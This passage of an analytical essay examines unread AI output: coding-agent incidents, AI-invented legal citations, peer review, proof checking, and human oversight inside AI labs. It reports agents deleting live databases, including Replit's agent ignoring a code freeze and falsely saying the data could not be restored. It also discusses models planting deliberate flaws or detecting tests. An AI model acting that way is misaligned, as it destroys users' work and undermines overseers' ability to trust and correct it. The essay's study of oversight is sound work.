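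Grigorev then asked the agent to delete the duplicates, and copied the old state file to the new computer. He did not notice when the agent unpacked that file and began using it. The agent said it would run "terraform destroy" because this would be cleaner than removing the duplicates through Amazon's command-line tool. Grigorev thought that sounded logical. But the state file the agent was now using described the live platform for his online courses, so the command deleted the platform's database and its automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of students' homework and projects.

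Reading the list of what Terraform was about to destroy would probably have prevented this. Terraform can print that list in advance, and the live database would have been on it. Grigorev had already caught one mistake that evening by noticing that a list looked wrong, so it is reasonable to think he would have caught this one. Reading only the command would not have helped, because "terraform destroy" is the same command whether the state file describes some duplicates or the business's entire infrastructure. Grigorev now reviews every plan himself, and agents no longer run Terraform commands for him.

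Other precautions could have prevented the loss. Claude had advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Deletion protection, which he has since switched on, might have blocked the command even if nobody had read it. Amazon's support staff found a copy of the database that he could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

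### Changes the user never saw

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", and that he posted screenshots in which the agent acknowledged ignoring this instruction.

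This is a poor example of rubber-stamp approval, because Lemkin had nothing to approve. He might well have caught the deletion by reading the change first, but he had asked for that chance and didn't get it. Zhong and colleagues describe the same weakness in 56 of their reports, where agents failed to follow users' instructions. In 28 of these, the software dropped the instruction from the model's context when it condensed a long session. A written request to see every change therefore cannot replace software that blocks each change until somebody has seen it.

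Replit responded mostly with technical fixes of that kind. According to Fortune (2025), the company separated development databases from live ones, improved its system for restoring data and developed a mode in which the agent can only plan. Fortune also reports that the agent told Lemkin he could not restore the data, but he did. If he had accepted that answer without checking it, he might have lost the data for good.

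### The missing rules at Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, drew wide attention in early 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, wrote that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers browsed the site like ordinary visitors and found within minutes that anyone could read and alter its entire database. The database held 35,000 email addresses, agents' private messages, and 1.5 million access tokens that a stranger could use to take over agents' accounts.

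In his statement, Schlicht said who wrote the code but not whether anyone read it. He also said he had "vibe-coded" the site, but people use that term loosely. He did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. The code probably went unread, but nobody has confirmed this.

Reading the code might not have helped much. The site's public code contained a database key, but Supabase, the database service, designed that key to be public. A separate set of rules about who may see which rows is what protects the data, and Moltbook lacked those rules. Someone reading line by line would have found no faulty line, and would have had to know that the rules should exist to notice that they were missing. A developer with Supabase experience might have checked for them immediately, while a founder without it could have read everything and seen nothing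 wrong.

A simple test would have been more reliable than reading the code. Wiz queried the database for private records without logging in and received them. The case is good evidence that somebody launched a site without checking its security, which people also did before AI could write code, but it is weaker evidence that the failure came from not reading the code.

### Amazon's disputed outages

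The Amazon incidents are harder to use as evidence because the company disputes the most important facts. PC Gamer relays a Financial Times report on an interruption to Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. The newspaper's sources said the interruption lasted 13 hours and began when an AI coding tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment". One source said engineers had let the tool work "without intervention".

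Amazon replied that misconfigured access controls, not AI, caused the problem, and that it affected only a cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. The company said it had since required peer review for access to live production systems.

Both accounts could be true, since the permissions would have let the tool delete a live environment that it then chose to delete. Neither account makes clear whether anybody saw the proposal to delete it. An engineer who saw it would probably have questioned it, but one who lets a tool work "without intervention" may have read the command and agreed with it.

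A second dispute concerns Amazon's shopping website. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the site had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, including six hours when shoppers could not check out. According to the Financial Times, an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer series of incidents, but the phrase was removed before a meeting about them. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

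If Amazon's account is right, the engineer read the advice and believed it, so this is not a case of unread output, though it may be one of automation bias. Reading the advice more closely would not have revealed how old the wiki was. The engineer needed either to check the source or to know the system well enough to find the advice surprising.

Press reports also said that Amazon now requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon denied this, but Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* presents additional senior reviews of AI-assisted changes as fact. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, describes a broader rule: during a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, engineers must get two reviews before deploying a change. Amazon's denial concerns special rules for engineers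 who use AI tools, so it does not contradict a rule that applies to everyone.

### Blaming AI by assumption

Many popular examples are weaker than any of these. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, complained about an obvious fault on Anthropic's website that affected every paying customer. It noted that Claude Code generates around 80% of the company's code, and concluded that "we can assume" Claude Code also generated much of the website.

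That is a sensible guess about who wrote the code, but it gives no information about whether anyone read it and little about whether AI was to blame. If AI writes 80% of a company's code and makes as many mistakes per line as people do, about 80% of the company's bugs will be in AI-written code. As that share approaches 100%, almost any software failure will involve AI-written code. Someone could have found this fault by opening the website, so the lapse was in testing.

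### The missing cases of slow repair

The theory of comprehension debt predicts accidents in which something breaks and the repair is slow because nobody understands the system. None of these incidents fits that description. Grigorev's day-long wait was for Amazon to recover a copy of his database, and he rebuilt much of the rest fairly quickly in the meantime.

Moltbook seems to be a counterexample. Its founder had written none of the code, yet the team closed the last hole less than three hours after Wiz reported the first. But the team had unusual help, because outside experts were telling it exactly what was wrong. The repair also took four rounds, and after the first, private messages were still exposed and strangers could still edit posts. Perhaps nobody at Moltbook fully understood the database, although Wiz regards such gradual repair as common on new platforms.

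Storey's student team and the developers who described code they could not restructure are still better evidence of slow repairs than public accounts of accidents. Those accounts may leave the problem out, because a company explaining an outage normally says how long it lasted and what caused it, but has little reason to add that its engineers spent most of that time working out what their own code did.

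### Accidents get reported, and uneventful code does not

People who approve a command without reading it rarely post about it on GitHub if nothing goes wrong, so published accounts don't show how often disasters follow unread commands. Ten published disasters would be one per 1,000 sessions if there were 10,000 sessions with unread commands, but one per million if there were ten million. Readers would see the same ten accounts in both cases and get the same impression of the risk.

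The study by Zhong and colleagues has the same limitation. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of 290 reports, or 28%. Whether that is alarming depends on how often people use automatic approval. In Anthropic's records, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. If other products were similar, 28% is close to what one would expect if automatic approval made no difference. This comparison is far too rough to show that bypassing the checks is safe, because it covers different products and dates, and some reports may not have said how the user had set up the agent. The study also has more reports about Claude Code (97) than about Codex (61), but Claude Code may also have had more users, or users who complained more publicly, so the counts don't show that it is more dangerous.

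Reports can also understate the danger. In 8% of the reports that said whether the user noticed the harm, the user never did, and security researchers described the problem instead. The true share is presumably higher. A slow failure like the online shop's might never count as an AI accident, because the shop would probably record the double charges as a payment bug.

Later accounts of these incidents add further errors. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered his data. The entry on Grigorev, the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), says he lost his data, but Amazon restored it within about a day. Both entries label their summaries as AI-generated. Anyone using this register to count permanent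 losses would wrongly include at least these two.

Such collections rarely include successful reviews either. In one exception among the 290 reports, a user asked Copilot to move a file, Copilot proposed deleting the entire folder, and the permission prompt stopped it. Most people who catch a bad command probably refuse it and carry on working, so nobody knows how many accidents they prevent.

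## Reports, court filings and papers accepted unread

Grigorev learned that something was wrong when his course platform went down, but somebody who files a report with an invented reference gets no such warning. Code has to run, and tests can catch some of what a reader misses. A report only informs its readers, so its errors can go unnoticed for years. The recipient may also make a decision from an AI tool's summary instead of reading the report.

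### One brief and its readers

*Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California employment case, shows that many people can each assume someone else has read a document. The plaintiff lost and appealed. Her lawyer drafted the briefs himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and ran the results through other AI tools to look for errors. He admitted to the Court of Appeal that he then filed them without reading them (September 2025 opinion, on FindLaw). Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were fake, according to a University of Wisconsin–Madison law library post (2025).

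| Reader | What others could assume | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lawyer who signed | He had read the brief and the cases it cited | He had read neither the final brief nor the cases |
| The other AI tools | They would find ChatGPT's errors | The fake quotations survived |
| The opposing lawyers | They would look for weaknesses in the brief | They apparently noticed nothing until the court raised the matter |
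| The judges | They would check the law for themselves | They looked for the quotations and could not find them |

The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, says the AI tools amplified each other's fabrications. The lawyer's account supports only the weaker claim that the later tools failed to remove them.

Unlike in most of the software accidents, the harm here clearly came from not reading, and an ordinary reading would probably have prevented it. The lawyer had written the first drafts, so he might have noticed quotations he had never put there if he had read the final version, and looking up a few of them would have shown whether they were real. The harm was modest because the appeal had little merit anyway, but the judges had to spend time looking for cases that did not exist.

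The court fined the lawyer $10,000. It saw nothing inherently wrong with using AI, but said it is "a fundamental duty of attorneys to read the legal authorities they cite". That duty is broader than what most companies require of a code reviewer, because it covers the sources as well as the document. Another California appeal court soon agreed, in an opinion also on FindLaw, that lawyers cannot delegate this checking to technology.

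The court also refused to make the losing side pay the opposing lawyers' fees, partly because those lawyers had not reported the fake quotations. Lawyers have a strong motive to find faults in what they receive, and in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, the opposing lawyers did challenge the fake cases. Most reports and memos go to people who have no such motive.

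### Counting invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps the best-known count of court cases involving AI-invented material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the count stood at 2,334 on November 23, 2026. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database is mostly limited to decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material, so it misses invented citations that no judge noticed or mentioned.

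Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). A separate tracker for Britain reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

Charlotin's quarterly case counts for 2026 fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models for the decline. This may be right, but the counts for recent quarters are probably incomplete. The database listed 1,455 cases on May 17. The November figures include about 1,630 cases decided before that date, assuming second-quarter decisions were spread evenly, so Charlotin must have added about 175 older cases later. Similar additions could erase the drop from 435 to 376.

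Charlotin does not think there are that many cases, all things considered, though his financial interest lies in saying otherwise because he has built a commercial tool that detects invented citations. A few thousand cases are a tiny share of the filings that courts around the world receive. But invented citations are the easiest kind of error to prove, so their number is a poor guide to how many filings nobody has properly read.

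### What a citation checker misses

Software can check whether a cited case exists and contains the quoted words. This is the closest thing a legal brief has to a test suite, and Hicks's organization, the Free Law Project, builds free tools that do this.

A real case, quoted accurately, can still fail to support the argument it is cited for. Suppose an employer's lawyer argues that workers need not be paid for travel time and cites a case about commuting. This employer's workers drive between job sites during the day. A citation checker would find nothing wrong, but anyone who read the case would probably see the problem within minutes.

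*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations in a brief but left in the false claims about the law. A checker would then have had less to find, because there were no quotations to look up.

Lawyers' research tools have a similar weakness. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article in which leading AI research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up real legal documents before answering. Newer tools may do better. The library also describes a state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they identify "exist and are accurately cited". Software could do much of that checking without anyone reading the cases.

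The best-known example outside the courts is a report that Deloitte Australia wrote for the Australian government, for about A$440,000, on a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. The firm and the government department had both accepted the report before Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that it cited works that do not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Rudge already knew the field, and he became suspicious because the report attributed to another Sydney academic a book he had never heard of. Deloitte agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its fee, and its corrected version disclosed the use of a language model.

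The department said that the report's recommendations had not changed. This is only partly reassuring, because if removing the invented sources changed no recommendation, the recommendations had never depended on those sources, and readers had been wrong to take them as support.

A major KPMG report on AI was full of AI hallucinations, according to Hale's *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (2026). Research papers contain hallucinations too, and preLights' *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) highlights a large-scale study of citations to papers that do not exist.

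### Quick to write, slow to check

An unread document can also move work from the sender to the recipient. In September 2025, researchers from Stanford University and BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, published a survey of 1,150 full-time US workers about *workslop*, AI-generated work that looks finished but does little to advance the task. About 40% said they had received some in the previous month, and they reported spending almost two hours dealing with each instance. The researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month for each affected worker, or over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000.

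These figures are shaky. The $9 million comes from multiplying $186 by 12 months and about 4,100 affected workers, and the $186 rests on people's own estimates of their time. Recipients often have to guess whether AI produced a bad memo, and once they have a derogatory term for AI-generated work, they may apply it to bad work from any source. The survey has no comparable figure for the poor work that people sent each other before AI. It also leaves out what the sender gained. If a sender saves three hours and the recipient loses two, the company still gains an hour.

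Open-source projects have a harder version of this problem because anyone can send them a document. Curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, used to pay people who reported security holes. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many written with AI. By his figures, over 15% of reports once described a real security hole, but fewer than 5% did in 2025.

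If two volunteers each spend an hour on every report, they put in about 13 hours for each real security hole when 15% of reports are valid, and 40 hours when 5% are. Even at the lower rate, they can't safely skim, because one report in twenty describes a hole that criminals could use. Stopping payments for reports removes a reason to send bad ones, and nobody has to work out which ones AI wrote. It may also discourage some skilled people who would have sent good reports.

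### When it matters who wrote it

Some documents are useful only because a particular person produced them, and even a careful reader may not notice that AI produced them instead. In an English assault case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a victim personal statement that would achieve "the highest sentence". Such statements tell the court in a victim's own words how a crime has affected them. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but said no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way.

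Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026, including that case, affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. A judge could have read the whole statement without finding an error, because the problem was who had written it.

Fortnow (2026) writes in *How Will We Judge?* that many of the recommendation letters computer science departments receive now seem to be AI-generated, which makes them less informative. A department wants to know what somebody who has worked with the candidate thinks, and it can't learn that from a fluent letter the recommender barely looked at.

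Peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers before publication, also depends on someone reading the work. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, were entirely AI-generated. The company benefits from alarm about AI text, and its software can make mistakes. Some reviewers may also have read the paper closely and given an AI model detailed notes to write up, so the estimate doesn't show how many reviews came from people who hadn't read the paper.

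Suppose, though, that it were, and that every paper had four reviews. If AI-written reviews were spread at random, 61% of papers would get at least one, but only about 1 in 500 would get no human-written reviews.

### Making the signatory pay

Courts deal with unread filings mainly by punishing the person who signed. Whether that gets a lawyer to read depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught. Suppose looking up the 23 quotations in a brief like the one in *Noland* takes four hours at $300 an hour, or $1,200. A $10,000 fine then makes checking worthwhile only if the chance of being fined is above 12%. If courts notice half of the briefs with invented quotations, more than 24% of unchecked briefs would have to contain them for checking to be worthwhile.

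That was probably true of careless ChatGPT use in 2023. As AI models invent fewer quotations, the same fine gives lawyers less reason to check, just as better coding agents give programmers less reason to read each change. Lawyers also risk their reputation and their licence, which may matter more to them than the fine. But most of the cases involve people who represent themselves and have no licence to lose.

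A signature is also weak evidence that someone read a document if they received it late. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke professional rules over a brief that cited authorities invented by AI. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility. Leniency toward someone who owns up is reasonable, but a lawyer who expects it has less reason to refuse a brief that arrives an hour before the deadline.

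In Mosier and colleagues' experiment with airline pilots, making the pilots more accountable did not significantly improve their performance. A fine is a stronger incentive than anything in that experiment. But even if liability changes nobody's behavior, it settles who should bear the cost of an error.

### Disclosure and limits on volume

Academic conferences can't fine anyone, so many ask authors to disclose how they used AI. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text for its 2026 edition. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the conference will allow such text in 2027 if authors disclose it and take full responsibility for it.

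Disclosure takes little effort, and it makes sense where readers care who wrote the words, as with the victim statement. It is much less useful for judging whether an author understands a paper. Two researchers could both truthfully write "We used AI to find and write the proof" even if one spent a month studying the result and the other never opened it. Fortnow adds that once employers use disclosures to judge people, authors will word them carefully, and perhaps misleadingly.

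Conferences have also started to limit how many papers people can submit. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. For 2027 it limited each author to five. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives an expected total of 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list shows 1,665. The selection committee has 99 members, who can ask outside experts to help with reviews. ICLR submissions rose from 20,000 for 2026 to 60,000 for 2027.

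A limit of five papers per author affects only people who would have submitted more. If 800 authors who used to write one paper a year now write two, submissions double, but each author is still well below the limit. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) points out that the limit may also hurt students of a very active adviser, since the adviser's name can appear on only five papers.

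ICLR allows 20 papers per author but only one from people who have never published at a major conference in the field. The one-paper limit does more than the 20-paper limit to prevent a flood of submissions from newcomers, though it also blocks a newcomer's second good paper. CVPR, a computer vision conference, allows 25 papers per author. But if none of a paper's authors has the publication record to serve as a reviewer, each of them may submit only one such paper. This rule at least ties how much reading authors demand to how much they can do for others.

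### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Limiting the number of submissions would make sense even if all of them were correct. STOC's organizers worry that AI lets people make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. In most fields, somebody has to understand a result to find out whether it is right, but in mathematics a computer can now check a result that nobody understands.

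The check uses a *proof assistant*, a program such as Lean, and works as follows:

1. The author, who may be an AI, states the theorem in a formal language in which every symbol has an exact definition.
2. The author writes the proof in the same language, as a series of steps that each rely on definitions, logical rules or theorems already in the library.
3. A small core program checks every step, and rejects the whole proof if a single one does not follow.

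Passing this check is much stronger evidence than passing software tests, because a proof applies to every case the theorem covers, while tests check only the cases somebody thought of. This is true regardless of who wrote the proof or whether anyone has read it.

People still have to read the statement of the theorem. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers. An author who forgets this can end up with a valid proof of something they did not mean. But a statement and its definitions may take up a page when the proof takes up thousands of lines, so there is much less to read.

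The Lean check leaves out something close to what Naur called a theory. Suppose a paper proves that a method finds the shortest route through any network in which no link has a negative length. A reader may want to know whether the method needs that condition or the author found it convenient, and whether the same idea would work for a related problem. Lean accepts the proof whatever the answers are. STOC's organizers expect that authors who do not understand their own papers could not answer such questions and would give talks of little use to the audience.

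The loss is easy to overstate. Unlike the online shop's retry code, a theorem does not break when circumstances change. A theorem about retrying for one hour stays true, but anyone who wants to retry for two days has to prove a new one. An engineer who only needs to know that a method works has no comprehension debt, because they can rely on the theorem without understanding its proof, as people rely on compilers.

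When nobody reads a proof, people who could build on its ideas lose out. After GPT-5.4 Pro proved a conjecture that Paul Erdős and two colleagues had posed in 1966, a mathematician who had worked on it for many years noticed that the proof took a surprising approach. Since 1935, researchers had moved this kind of problem from analysis into probability, but the AI's proof did not. Other mathematicians can now try the same approach elsewhere. A proof assistant could have confirmed the proof without anyone noticing the new idea.

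Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) suggests that once software checks the proofs, referees could spend more time judging whether a paper deserves publication. That would be a better use of experts than looking for algebra mistakes. But referees may have judged a paper's merit partly by working through its proof, much as Microsoft's programmers learned about a program by looking for defects in it. If so, referees who stop checking proofs will need another reason to study them.

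### Asking the author to explain

STOC requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one visible author explains the paper. Authors may use AI to prepare the video but must present it themselves, and STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. The paper remains the main object of review, and reviewers do not have to watch the video. But they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*.

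An author who understands the work can record a video in an afternoon, while one who does not has to study the paper first or fake the talk, so the rule mostly burdens the people it is meant to stop. Computational Complexity's post on the rules says that an AI-generated video of the author would be too expensive for now, and that an AI-written script would probably be easy to spot. Neither seems likely to remain true for many more editions of STOC. The post also raises a concern about authors who are not native English speakers, which is more serious because STOC can reject a paper over the talk alone.

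A live conversation also tests understanding much better than a recording, because the listener can ask questions. An author can memorise a clear account of the main idea without knowing what would happen if one of the assumptions changed.

Some theory faculty want universities to use such conversations in hiring. Their statement, quoted by Fortnow, asks departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, and to test the candidate's understanding of them more thoroughly. A department could use a "chalk talk" at the blackboard or a longer technical interview. As a department chair, Fortnow once asked each candidate to upload only one paper, and he is not sure his colleagues always read it. An interview at least makes it obvious when the interviewers have not read the paper. Fortnow suggests that an AI could conduct the interview,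 but suspects departments would be uneasy about this.

A department that interviews six candidates can easily spend an extra hour with each. If two committee members questioned authors for an hour about every STOC submission, it would take 3,330 hours of members' time, or about 34 hours for each of the 99 members. Doing this for a random 5% of submissions would take each member less than two hours. All authors would have some reason to prepare, since any of them could be picked, but some might risk not preparing if the chance was only 5%.

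## What a workforce that no longer reads can oversee and correct

An hour of questions can show whether anyone understands a piece of work. Understanding it matters most when the work is wrong and somebody has to correct it, perhaps long after anyone last looked at it.

### The steps of a correction

To correct a fault, people have to notice it, find its cause, work out what else depends on the faulty part, and change or withdraw that part without doing new damage. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, noticing a fault requires that a warning sign be available and that the person in charge detect it and interpret it correctly.

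People can notice many faults in work they have never read. For example, an online shop's customers would complain about being charged twice. But nobody complains about a slow leak of private data until they learn of it, so someone has to look for it.

Programmers can also sometimes find the cause of a fault without reading the code. If a company merges 1,000 changes a month and discovers a four-month-old fault, any of about 4,000 changes could have introduced it. If the programmers have a test that exposes the fault, they can run it on the version from halfway through that period, see which half contains the first faulty version, and repeat the process on that half. Twelve tests are enough. At the shop, though, a realistic test would take more than a day, so twelve in a row would take about two weeks. The search would also identify only the change that set off the double charges, the extension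 from one hour to two days. The programmers would not learn from it that the payment company's labels expire.

The shop could still stop the double charges by going back to one hour, since undoing a recent change takes almost no understanding. Undoing an old change is harder because later changes may rely on it, and people who haven't read the work will struggle most with working out which ones do. Software can list which parts of a program call which others, but that list would not include the 24-hour limit because it was another company's rule.

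| Step | What people can do without having read the work | Where they then depend on AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice the fault | Respond to complaints, crashes and alarms | Finding faults with no visible symptoms |
| Find its cause | Search old versions with a test that exposes the fault | Explaining why the change caused it |
| Work out what depends on it | List the recorded connections between parts | Finding assumptions that nobody recorded |
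| Change or withdraw it | Undo a recent change | Repairing old code and judging whether the repair is safe |

People who have not read their program can therefore often stop a fault, but they need an agent to repair it. That may be good enough for the shop, which can live with one-hour retries in the meantime. It is much riskier when they cannot return to the old version, for instance because the new one has already converted years of customer records to a new format.

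### Stepping in without practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described the human side of this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails. But failures tend to happen in unusual conditions, which demand more skill than normal operation, and people who only watch get little practice. Haldar applies the argument to coding agents, saying that people have to keep enough understanding to catch rare failures while the agent does the work that used to give them that understanding.

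As agents introduce fewer serious faults, reviewers get less practice at finding them. Suppose a reviewer reads 20 changes a week and finds half of the serious faults in them. If 2% of changes contain such a fault, the reviewer finds one about every five weeks. If 0.5% do, the reviewer finds one about every 20 weeks. For this reason, Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training.

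Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that approving an agent's work properly takes more mental work than current interfaces support. They say the approver has to judge each decision as an expert would, anticipate unintended effects, follow a plan of many steps, and keep the agent's goals and earlier actions in mind.

It is much less certain that experienced reviewers lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin tested people learning a new tool, and none of the software experiments followed expert reviewers long enough to detect such a loss. The closest evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, experienced doctors found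 at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the drop, but it suggests that experts can get worse at a search within months of getting AI help with it.

Such a loss matters only if someone will need the skill again. If the AI is always available and finds more growths than doctors did without it, patients may still be better off. In software, the loss matters most when the AI itself is under suspicion.

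### Where new experts come from

Bainbridge also noticed that early automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience. Senior engineers who supervise agents today are like the early operators, since most learned by writing and repairing code themselves.

A shortage of successors would appear slowly. Suppose a company has 20 people who can diagnose its main system without help, and a tenth of them leave each year. If it trains two replacements a year, the number stays at 20. If it trains only one, it still has about 16 experts after five years, and the number keeps falling towards 10. If it trains none, it has about 12 after five years. A manager who looks only at whether this year's emergencies went well may not notice either decline.

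People who learn with AI can still become experts, and how teachers use the tools seems to matter more than whether they use them. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* cites a review of 72 studies of AI in programming education, which found short-term efficiency gains that carried over only weakly to students' independent work. It also cites an analysis of studies across science and engineering subjects, in which the average benefit to learning disappeared after a correction for unpublished results. Individual results in that analysis varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any particular course.

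The same review recommends asking students to explain their programs aloud, find a defect, or make a change some time after finishing. A company could train junior staff this way. But it would pay them for work that an agent could do faster, and another employer might hire them once they were good at it.

### Unread work inside AI laboratories

AI companies use their models to build the next ones. Bodkin and colleagues cite statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic's figure had passed 90% by September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October.

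AI is also taking over more of the research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all three without understanding the result. OpenAI says it has an "automated research intern" that completes well-defined tasks under human direction, according to Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans*.

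None of these figures measures how much of the work people read. A few researchers have said publicly that they read very little of it. Daniel Selsam, who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years, wrote in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that researchers "are losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. Bodkin and colleagues quote Selsam as adding, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also quote roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who saw no choice but to have one AI model read another's output, and who wrote, "i think even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

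These statements come from three people at two companies, and Selsam was writing to warn the public about AI. Other teams still review code. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) describes a talk by OpenAI's Brian Yang about building the company's advertising product for ChatGPT with no human-written code. The team used several layers of tests and reviewed pull requests in batches. According to Business Report, people at OpenAI still set research priorities, evaluate results, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The statements are still good evidence that some people who build these models have stopped reading the code and regard this as recent.

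### How a fault could reach a trained model

A laboratory's code determines which data a model learns from, which answers earn rewards in training, and which version of the model the laboratory keeps. A fault in this code can change the model's *weights*, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves. Fixing the code afterwards does not fix a model it has already trained. The shop could go back to one-hour retries in minutes, but a laboratory may not discover the fault, and if it does, it may have to repeat an expensive training run.

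Bodkin and colleagues give a fictional example that an AI model drafted and they edited. A team builds a program that tries many ways of training a model, combines each version's scores for accuracy, absence of old errors and safety, and passes the best version to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code. When a run stops before the program has measured everything, the program fills each gap with the median score of the completed runs.

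Suppose three completed runs scored 60, 70 and 80 for safety. A fourth run that stopped before the safety test would get a 70. If its accuracy was high enough, it could win even though nobody had measured its safety, and the other teams would then build on it. Somebody looking at the final ranking couldn't tell from the numbers that the 70 wasn't a real measurement.

An AI model could also introduce a flaw deliberately if training gave it goals its developers did not intend. Selsam fears models may be close to biasing the advice they give on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people want. A deliberate flaw would be harder to find than an accidental one because the model would have reason to disguise it.

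Selsam worries mainly that tests of a model's behaviour are losing their value, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. If that is right, laboratories need evidence that does not depend on how a model behaves in a test. People who understand how the model was trained could provide some of that evidence, but not all of it. Even a researcher who has read every line of the training code cannot predict everything the trained model will do, since much of its behaviour comes from the data.

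### How much understanding is enough

In *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) try to define the least understanding that someone in a given role needs for meaningful oversight. They call this the "Cognitive Integrity Threshold". It has three components: checking more than whether an output sounds plausible, reconstructing the reasoning under time pressure, and recognising when to stop and call for help. Strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. An engineer who sees at once that the shop's payments have gone wrong but cannot work out why is below the threshold.

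Overseeing and correcting AI output doesn't require the ability to do the whole job by hand. A developer can forget a programming language's syntax but must still know what must always be true of the program and how it can fail. To test this knowledge, Lin and colleagues suggest that developers diagnose a planted bug or trace the causes of a past incident without AI. They describe the sign of failure in software as debugging only by handing the problem back to the AI.

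Lin and colleagues propose a threshold of understanding below which oversight fails. They argue that the collapse is often sudden, because AI hides the gaps in people's knowledge until something unusual happens. That explains why a collapse could come as a surprise, but not why it would happen at a particular level of understanding. Understanding could decline smoothly, with each small loss making one more kind of emergency unmanageable. They report no measurements that would locate the threshold for any job. Their practical advice does not depend on a threshold. If people in a role cannot understand what they approve, they advise the organization to redesign the work, narrow the role, or give the responsibility to somebody who can.

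Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants, contains a looser version of this requirement. According to *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), the people overseeing such a system should be able to understand its capacities and limitations and interpret its output correctly. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, add that they should stay aware of automation bias and be able to disregard or reverse the output. Most high-risk systems originally had to comply by August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the deadline to December 2, 2027.

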